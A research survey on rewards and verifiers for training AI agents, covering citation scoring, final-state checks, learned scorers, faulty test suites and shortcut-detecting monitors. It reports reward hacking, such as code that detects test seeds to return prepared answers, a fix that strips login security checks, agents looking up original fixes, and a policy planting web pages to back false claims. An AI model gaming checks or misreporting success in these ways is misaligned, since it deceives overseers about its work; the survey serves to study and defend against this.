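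The team gave equal weight to this score and a rule that compares the policy's boxes and descriptions with reference ones. Overlap with the reference boxes was 0.311 with the combination, 0.252 with the rule alone and 0.195 with the reward model alone. The rule rewards this overlap directly, so the measure is biased against the reward model. Accuracy was between 98% and 99% in all three cases, but fell to 91% when the reward model had three-quarters of the weight. This drop is hard to explain and suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run.

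Deng and colleagues also tested whether the evidence could persuade other judges that an image was fake. This is a weak test of honesty because every image tested was fake, so an invented flaw would have counted as a success if it convinced the judge.

Their reward model has an advantage over one that scores citations, because the image it receives contains the evidence. To check a cited article, someone first has to fetch the text, and publishers' websites may block automated access.

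### What a policy can still exploit

The table sorts the text methods by what they check. In the middle three, a claim counts as supported if the scorer's own evidence agrees with it, whatever source the answer cites.

| Method | Source exists | Support for the claim | Source is reliable | What can still score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's labelers | Yes | Yes | Partly | A one-sided choice of passages |
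| GopherCite's raters | Yes | Yes | No | Quotations out of context |
| Claim-by-claim score | No | Yes | No | Fake references for true claims |
| All-or-nothing reward | No | Contradictions only | No | False claims that no retrieved page covers |
| Preference score plus factual check | No | Yes, often from memory | No | Attractive answers that fail the check |
| Database lookup | Yes | No | No | Real but irrelevant papers |
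| Citation reward for search agents | Yes | Yes | No | Accurate citations of unreliable pages |

Source reliability is the least developed check. Only WebGPT instructed its labelers to consider it, and most of the automated methods rely on a search engine to rank reliable pages above unreliable ones. A judge that checks only whether a page supports a claim will accept a page that someone wrote to support that claim.

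The policy itself could plant a page to support its claims. Nakano and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If a model happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior. WebGPT could only search and follow links, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues' agents could only search, open pages and find text in them, but many current agents can fill in forms and publish pages. None of these training experiments seems to have tested what happens when a planted page supports a false claim.

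Collecting web pages before training protects the scorer from anything a policy might publish during training, but not from false pages that were already online. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected their pages this way, mainly to save time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues searched the live web for each claim, which keeps the evidence current but would let in new pages.

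## Rewards that run the code or inspect the finished work

An agent that books a hotel room leaves a record of its reasoning, actions, tool outputs and closing message. It should also leave a reservation in the hotel's system. The agent can write a false claim into the record, but it can't create a reservation just by writing that one exists. A scorer that looks up the reservation is therefore harder to mislead than one that reads the record.

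Parts of the record can also be reliable if the training software keeps them. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the software stores every result from the program that checks the policy's code and calculates the reward from them. If the policy writes that its code passed, the reward doesn't change.

Checks on the final state can go wrong if they ignore the starting state or examine only part of the result. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to issue a permit. An agent that did nothing earned a reward of 0.2, because a document already in the system met one of the conditions. In another task, the agent had to archive files before deleting them. The check confirmed that the archives existed but missed an extra one that the task did not allow. The fix was to compare the complete final file system with the expected one.

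### A verifier that does its own checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system in which language models choose and run the checks, but an ordinary program decides the verdict. It examines a finished attempt in five steps:

1. A model reads the record and lists the agent's claims, noting which depend on which. It does this before any checks, so their results can't influence the list.
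2. A model works out what the finished work must satisfy. It receives only the task and some information about the starting state. The agent's account can't persuade it to accept an easier goal, such as passing the tests supplied with the task.
3. A critic looks for a result that would meet all these requirements without completing the task, or a correct result that would fail one of them. Either leads to a revised list.
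4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate.
5. The program combines the results. A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and if all the evidence for the finished work comes from the record, the verdict is "unverified".

The team tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. They replayed the recorded commands to rebuild the state each attempt had left. On 53 tasks the choice of attempt made no difference, because all five had passed or all five had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of the other 36. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which scores only the transcript, did so on 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

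The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The best published version of the transcript scorer, which uses a different model, gets about 28 of the 36 right. The test also counted a tie for first place as a success if one of the tied attempts had passed. Ties are more likely with a few possible verdicts than with continuous scores.

Two of the six failures came from checks that relied on the agent's own work. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier judged the repair against the agent's own repaired version. In two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only passing attempt because it read the instructions too literally. In the last two, it could not run the necessary checks.

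The rule about the record also leaves a gap, because it applies only when all the evidence comes from the record. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and write the fifth one to a file, but it ranked them wrongly. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the ranking from the agent's recorded output, and the verdict was "verified", presumably because checks on the file had passed. With a stronger model in the same roles, the verdict was "partial".

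Sometimes the verifier found a mistake that the benchmark had missed. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the program gave a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. An ordinary numerical bug would look much the same, but the agent had seen a similar failure in its own tests and left the code unchanged.

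These results cover selection among finished attempts, and no policy was trained against the verifier. A policy trained this way might learn to leave files that make circular checks pass, as the database repair did by accident.

### Operating the computer to check a task

For tasks on a desktop or phone, the verifier can use the same interface as the agent. Cui, Huang and colleagues built one called VAGEN (*Agentic Reward Modeling: Verifying GUI Agent via Progressive Trajectory-Grounded Interaction*, 2026).

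A language model first summarises the agent's steps, keeping what the agent observed and did but leaving out its plans. The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, then checks the summary and the last screenshot. If these don't show whether the agent completed the task, the verifier checks earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or operates the computer, for example by opening the order page of a shopping app to see whether the agent bought a book.

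The table shows results on 361 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. People judged which attempts had succeeded. The rates of accepted failures were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. FullTrajEval reads the agent's actions and its last 15 screenshots. ProRe also probes the computer, but the model that decides what to probe has no direct access to the screenshots.

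| Verifier | Accuracy, Claude's attempts | Failures accepted, Claude's attempts | Accuracy, UI-TARS 7B's attempts | Failures accepted, UI-TARS 7B's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullTrajEval | 84.7% | about 25% | 85.3% | about 11% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | about 19% | 88.4% | about 9% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | about 11% | 93.4% | about 5% |

OSWorld's test scripts also inspect the final state, but they reject some correct work. Measured against the scripts' results instead of human judgments, VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's attempts was only 83.1%, and it fell to 78.5% when VAGEN couldn't interact with the computer.

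The team also trained UI-TARS 7B on about 6,000 synthetic tasks with VAGEN as the reward. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when ProRe was the reward. This is better evidence than a selection test because the policy had a chance to exploit the verifier and still improved on a separate measure.

False narration could still mislead the verifier, because the summary keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen. If those include an invented confirmation, the verifier might stop before checking. The experiments used only ordinary attempts, with none rewritten to mislead a judge.

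### Combining tests with a learned scorer

*R2E-Gym* compared its learned scorer, which may be swayed by an agent's claims of success, with model-written tests. Such claims don't affect the test results, but the tests often fail to separate good code from bad.

The developers trained a second model to write test scripts with ten tests each. For each problem, they sampled several scripts and ran them on 26 attempted fixes. They also ran the project's existing tests to reject changes that broke something else.

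| How the attempt was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned scorer | 42.8% |
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combined method first keeps the attempts that the learned scorer rates highest, then adds each one's learned score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of generated tests it passes. An attempt that passes nine tests with a learned score of 0.95 gets 9.95, while one that passes ten with a learned score of 0.55 gets 10.55. Within this shortlist, a confident claim of success can therefore break a tie but can't make up for a failed test. It can still help a bad attempt onto the shortlist or keep a good one off it.

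Correct and wrong attempts often tie. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct attempt from the best-ranked wrong one. Many tests passed even before the bug was fixed, or failed on the correct solution. On a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong code and failed correct code.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Faulty tests can also get into training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined released attempts that researchers had used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers had kept each attempt because its code passed the task's tests, so the tests had served as a reward. Rajan added this part after first posting the audit in June 2026.

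For each of 873 tasks, Rajan took an attempt whose code differed from the true fix and ran both on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results on an input that the task described.

Some of the results differed only in order or formatting, which doesn't make them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 cases and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model confirmed 56 of those and added 32 more, so the estimated rate ranges from 6.4%, if both models must agree, to 10.5%, if one is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The same method gave a rate of 5.4% for the data used to train R2E-Gym's own coding model.

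Some of the wrong fixes seemed tailored to the tests. One detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service.

A stronger model can find more ways to pass tests with wrong code. Rajan asked two models to write wrong code that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing code that behaved differently from the true fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Both models saw part of the true fix, which a policy normally wouldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. A test suite may therefore become too weak as policies improve.

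Benchmark results have the same problem, but estimates of its size vary widely. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for requirements that a passing attempt might have broken and write tests for them. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent confirmed that the task required the behaviour being tested. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests.

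On one of those benchmarks, DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues' method rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 as wrong. The two studies examined different attempts, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as wrong. Rajan counted an attempt as wrong only if two models flagged it and a stricter review agreed, though about 40% of the attempts he checked differed from the reference on a stated requirement.

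Writing better tests is hard. When Rajan asked a model for tests to block known wrong fixes, 61.9% of the usable ones failed on the true fix. When a judge predicted that a new test would block a wrong fix, it was correct only about half the time. Running each test on both fixes shows, without a judge, whether it accepts the true one and blocks the wrong one.

### What faulty tests do to a policy

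Rewarding wrong code doesn't always make the policy worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems for 400 steps. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and in the other from a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds.

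The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stronger ones. On new problems, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), less than the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced many of the same wrong outputs.

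The training method, GRPO, helps explain this. When a wrong answer and a right one to the same problem both pass, neither gains an advantage over the other. In about 12% of the groups with any passing answer, every passing answer was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong code. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measures.

Zhang's policies wrote short functions, and none learned to exploit the tests. Agents that can search a project's history or edit its tests have more ways to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that such an agent increasingly relied on shortcuts during training, like looking up the original fix. The team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and penalises suspicious ones. They updated the monitor's list of suspicious patterns as the policy found new shortcuts.

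| Benchmark | Passed without a shortcut, before and after adding the monitor | Passed with a shortcut, before and after adding the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |

The total pass rate, averaged over the three benchmarks, fell from about 69% to 61%. Test results alone would suggest that the monitor made the agent worse. The shortcut figures come from the same monitor that the policy trained against, so they leave out any shortcut the monitor missed.

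The monitor reads the record, while the tests run on the finished code. A genuine fix and a copied one can leave identical files, so inspecting those files can't entirely replace reading the record.

### Coverage and cost compared with learned scorers

Tests cover only what someone thought to check, and the Qwen team found them inadequate for the look and feel of web pages. The team first took rewards from judges that received screenshots or source code, and the policy responded by writing ever longer styling and script code. They then had a browser carry out a planned series of actions, such as clicks, and gave the judge the recording. Output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The judge still received the source code as well, so padding may still have had some influence.

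An agent that can run code may not do so. When the Qwen team used one to grade whole software projects, it often just read the code, sometimes repaired bugs before grading, and sometimes excused failing tests. Successive revisions to its instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best project from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules then lowered that share to 59.6%.

Learned scorers judge code without running it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a scorer to read the record of an agent's work and estimate the probability that its code was right. They argue that such a score is more informative than pass or fail, which can't rank two attempts that both fail. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw an extreme case of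 this while training a model to explain access-control decisions. When the reward depended only on the decision, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

Using the reward model SWE-RM in training raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points over training with tests alone. But SWE-RM's own training labels came from test results, so it can learn to repeat the tests' mistakes. Its input also includes the agent's own claims, which would not affect the result of running the code.

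Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check an attempt that took about three minutes and cost about two cents to produce. When Sun and colleagues let a working agent use it to catch mistakes, the agent passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. Such slow checks would be hard to use in reinforcement learning, where a policy may make hundreds of thousands of attempts. VAGEN's checks are shorter, averaging 17 steps for Claude's desktop tasks, compared with the 28 Claude took to attempt them, but the computer must remain in the state the agent left it in.

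Developers can reduce the cost per attempt by writing a check once and running it on every attempt. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the check from the task and the starting state before any attempt exists, so no agent can influence it, but the model has to guess how attempts will fail. Yao and colleagues' cheaper method closely examines a random sample of attempts and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the faulty attempts for 15.4% of the cost.

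A scorer that is good at picking the best of several attempts may still be a poor reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two learned scorers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The scorer that led to the collapse was worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones across the whole range, and its scores were a less reliable guide to the chance of success. Neither fault was visible in the selection results, and the selection results for Agent-as-a-Verifier could be missing similar faults.
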